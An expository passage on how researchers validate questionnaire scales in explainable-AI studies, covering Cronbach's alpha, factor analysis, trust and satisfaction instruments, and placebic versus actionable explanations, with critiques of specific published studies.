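### How researchers validate a scale

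A scale is a set of statements, called items, whose ratings researchers combine into a score. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) carried out most of the steps needed to validate a scale. Theirs measures how well people think they understand a model's input features, such as "credit score" or "neoplasm stage". An explanation that names a feature is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the feature means.

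The first step is to write items that cover the whole construct and nothing else. Rossberg and colleagues drew on earlier research and existing questionnaires, then revised their draft down to 28 items with the help of six experts, five lay people in two focus groups and 89 pilot participants.

Next, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features. The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis on half of this sample, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group may reflect a common cause, called a factor. The researchers found two factors and kept eight items for numerical features and nine for categorical features. They then tested this structure on the other half with a confirmatory factor analysis, and two factors fit much better than one.

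The first factor covers what a feature means and how it is measured, with items such as "I know what this feature measures." The second covers the feature's relation to the outcome, with items such as "I think that the feature is important for the outcome."

Factor analysis shows which items belong together, but researchers still have to decide what the items have in common. The second factor includes the item "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." People can understand why a lender's model uses postcodes and still consider it unfair. When a focus group suggested asking about fairness and bias, Rossberg and colleagues declined because fairness is not part of understanding, yet this item remained. The second factor therefore partly measures approval, so a team should not add the scores for the two factors.

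Researchers also check how a scale correlates with other measures. A scale has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with measures of the same or a closely related construct, and discriminant validity if it correlates clearly less with measures of other constructs. For example, a scale for perceived understanding should not correlate almost perfectly with a scale for liking the system.

The last step is retesting, in which the same people complete the scale again after a few days or weeks. Their scores should be similar if nothing relevant has changed. Rossberg and colleagues did not retest their participants. They acknowledge that their scale records only what people say they understand.

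### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Researchers often report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

For eight items with an average correlation of 0.54, alpha is (8 × 0.54) / (1 + 7 × 0.54) = 4.32 / 4.78 = 0.90, well above the customary minimum of 0.70. Three items with the same average correlation give only 0.78, so a team can raise alpha by adding items that are no better than the old ones.

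A high alpha shows that people answer the items consistently, but their answers can all be wrong. Someone who wrongly believes they understand a system will agree with "I understand the system", "The system makes sense to me" and "I know how the system works". In the insulin study, people's ratings of their understanding were consistent with each other but almost unrelated to how well they predicted the advice.

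A scale can have a high alpha even when its items measure more than one construct. Suppose a scale has four items about understanding and four about enjoyment. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.8, and items on different topics do not correlate. Of the 28 pairs, 12 are on the same topic, so the average correlation is 12 × 0.8 / 28 = 0.34. Alpha is then 0.81, although the scale mixes two unrelated constructs, which factor analysis would reveal.

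### The main instruments

| Instrument | What it is meant to measure | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | How satisfied people are with an explanation | 7 or 8 | "This explanation of how the [tool] works seems complete." |
| Trust between People and Automation scale | Trust and distrust in an automated system | 12 | "I am confident in the [system]." |
| XAI Trust Scale | Trust in an AI tool that explains itself | 8 | "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." |
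| Feature Understandability Scale | Perceived understanding of a model's inputs | 8 or 9 | "I know what this feature represents." |

#### Satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018. They asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped an item about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. It was the only item where agreement meant dissatisfaction, so a person who carelessly agrees with everything now gets the highest possible score.

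The statistical evidence for the scale is weak. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, apparently calculated from the 35 people's opinions about the items rather than from anyone's satisfaction with an explanation. They also report the average correlation between items as 0.71, which for eight items would give an alpha of 0.95, not 0.86.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale can distinguish good explanations from bad ones by having eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of devices such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The paper reports a p-value below 0.08, but its F value of 0.455 would give a p-value above 0.5. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight raters are far too few to show that.

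The published version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), warns that people may say they are satisfied even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. It lists seven items and omits the one about knowing when to trust the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* uses eight items and changes "useful to my goals" to "useful for the intended goals", so participants have to judge whether an explanation serves someone else's purpose. Scores from these versions are not strictly comparable.

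#### Trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust between People and Automation scale in 2000, and it has become the most widely used trust scale in research on people and AI. Seven items express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items into one score.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car apparently did not slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is larger than 5,000.

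A single factor fit the ratings poorly. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.157 for one factor and 0.103 for separate trust and distrust factors, so two factors fit clearly better but still not ideally. Alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, and the two scores correlated at −0.70. An earlier validation by Spain and colleagues also found two factors, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) criticises combining them.

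The combined score can hide important differences. A clerk who trusts the system on most claims but is wary of it on hospital claims might average 6 out of 7 on both the trust and distrust items. Reversing the distrust items gives this clerk a combined score of 4.3, almost the same as that of a clerk who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout.

It is less certain that trust and distrust are different attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues point out that trust correlated more strongly with positive emotions (0.41) than distrust did (−0.17), while distrust correlated more strongly with negative emotions. But all the distrust items are worded negatively, and the same pattern could appear if people tend to answer positive statements alike and negative statements alike, whatever the topic. Reporting separate scores for trust and distrust is sensible in either case.

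The scale clearly detected the difference between a working and a failing AI, which accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores. But the failures were blatant, so this does not show that the scale can detect the smaller changes in trust that an explanation might cause.

The XAI Trust Scale has less support. *Measures for explainable AI* assembles it from older scales and cites those scales' reliability, but a new selection of items needs its own validation. One item, about whether the tool works quickly, hardly concerns trust.

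#### Altered and missing items

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications using the Jian scale change its items. They also changed "system" to "AI", but then tested the altered scale, which researchers rarely do.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, show what can go wrong. They changed the items of a German trust scale to refer to the explanation instead of the system. Participants had to rate statements such as "The actions of the explanation can have negative consequences", although an explanation doesn't act. A technical error also removed one of the trust items. Alpha for the distrust items was only 0.68. The picture-based explanation tended to receive more distrust than plain accuracy figures (p = 0.070), but trust did not differ. They acknowledge that the missing item may have contributed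 to this discrepancy.

A team should therefore use a validated scale in full and publish the exact wording. If it has to change or drop an item, it should do so before collecting the main data and recheck the scale's factor structure and reliability. A team that drops items after seeing the results can choose the version that favours its own explanation, even unintentionally.

### Can people tell the constructs apart?

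Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared two ways of explaining why an AI had judged a product review to be fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other listed reasons in sentences written by a language model. The 166 participants saw both and rated which was better on satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort.

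Each scale was reliable, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But satisfaction and understandability correlated with each other at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at about 0.96. A common test of discriminant validity requires the correlation between two constructs to be lower than the square root of the share of variation that each explains in its own items. Satisfaction and understandability failed this test because their limits were 0.87 and 0.84. Only mental effort was clearly distinct, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the other scales.

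Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every rating. They still analysed the six constructs separately because earlier research treats them as distinct, and found a significant preference for the sentences on all six. The six results are better read as showing only that people preferred the sentences overall and found them less effortful. The study cannot show that the sentences improved understanding or trust in particular.

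The overlap does not always occur. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed seven ratings of counterfactual explanations. Trust, feasibility and consistency loaded mostly on one factor, and understandability on another. Asking participants which of two explanations is better, as Naveed and colleagues did, may encourage them to form one overall judgement and repeat it. A team that wants to draw separate conclusions about satisfaction and trust should first check in a pilot that its participants distinguish the two.

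### Explanations that contain no information

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but tells people nothing new. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, in which people asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier, some giving an empty reason such as needing to make copies. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people were willing to accept an uninformative reason when the inconvenience was small. Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

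If AI users behave the same way, they may be satisfied with explanations that teach them nothing. Shymanski and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In each, one group got no explanations, one got placebic explanations, and one got "actionable" explanations, which contained information people could use later.

In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), online workers practised chess puzzles with an AI's help and then solved others without it. One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous." The actionable version was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the AI (p = 0.851) or in how helpful they found the practice (p = 0.504). On the puzzles without AI help, people who had been given actionable explanations scored higher than those given placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not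 significantly higher than those given no explanations.

The test result is weak evidence, because the researchers discarded 44% of the attempts for being unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. These attempts could reflect poor learning as well as carelessness, so removing them may have distorted the comparison.

The second experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction*, is stronger. Its 189 participants, 63 per group, chose the ages at which people should start claiming a US Social Security pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. They then completed ten test cases without explanations, for a bonus. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits. The actionable explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to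 increase the monthly payments.

In the test, people were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. Actionable explanations led to smaller errors than placebic ones (p = 0.003). Compared with no explanation, they significantly increased the bonus (p = 0.036) but did not significantly reduce the error (p = 0.073). An equivalence test showed that the average errors after placebic explanations and after no explanation differed by less than half a year.

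Satisfaction with the AI was equivalent for the two kinds of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). A team that measured only satisfaction would have missed the difference in what people learned. Two of the three satisfaction items were about whether people enjoyed the AI or working with it, and an uninformative explanation can be just as pleasant as an informative one.

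Other items asked whether the explanations had helped. On these items, actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.091). With 63 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so people may still have noticed to some extent which explanations were useful. Those who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors (r = −0.32), but they had already seen their test results, which may have influenced their ratings.

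Placebic explanations did not raise satisfaction above the level without explanations in either experiment, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. The results support the narrower conclusion that, when people receive explanations, their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the content is useful. A team that wants to use satisfaction ratings as evidence of good content should include a group that receives placebic explanations. For the insurer, one such explanation could be "Refuse, because this claim should not be paid."

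### Checks for bias

Even a well-validated scale can give misleading results if the conditions differ in more than the explanation. In the chess experiment, the screen briefly blurred everything except the AI's latest message whenever it gave an explanation, so only people who received explanations were interrupted. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that annoyance lowered those people's ratings. Newen and colleagues gave one group accuracy figures and the other group the same figures plus pictures, so the groups also differed in how much information they received. A team can look for such problems in a pilot by timing each condition and asking participants about readability and layout. To claim that two presentations are equally usable, the team needs an equivalence test.

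Prior attitudes to AI also affect ratings. One participant in the study by Newen and colleagues wrote that he did not trust AI and never would. An explanation is unlikely to change such a person's trust score. In a small study, random assignment may still put more of these people in one group, so the team should measure attitudes before participants see the system and include the scores in its planned analysis.

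Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The purpose is easy to guess when they see a list of clear reasons next to a review with scattered coloured words, as in the study by Naveed and colleagues. Showing each person only one kind of explanation makes it harder to guess. Researchers can also ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings.

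Finally, a study can draw more attention to an explanation than it would get in normal use. The chess experiment displayed explanations in blue to attract attention and blurred the rest of the screen. This design can test what people learn from an explanation they have read, but not whether they would read it at work. Questionnaires have a similar effect, because someone who has just rated whether the reasons contain enough detail will probably read the next one more closely. The insurer should ask about attitudes to AI when clerks sign up, among other background questions, and leave all questions about the reasons until the clerks have decided their last claim.
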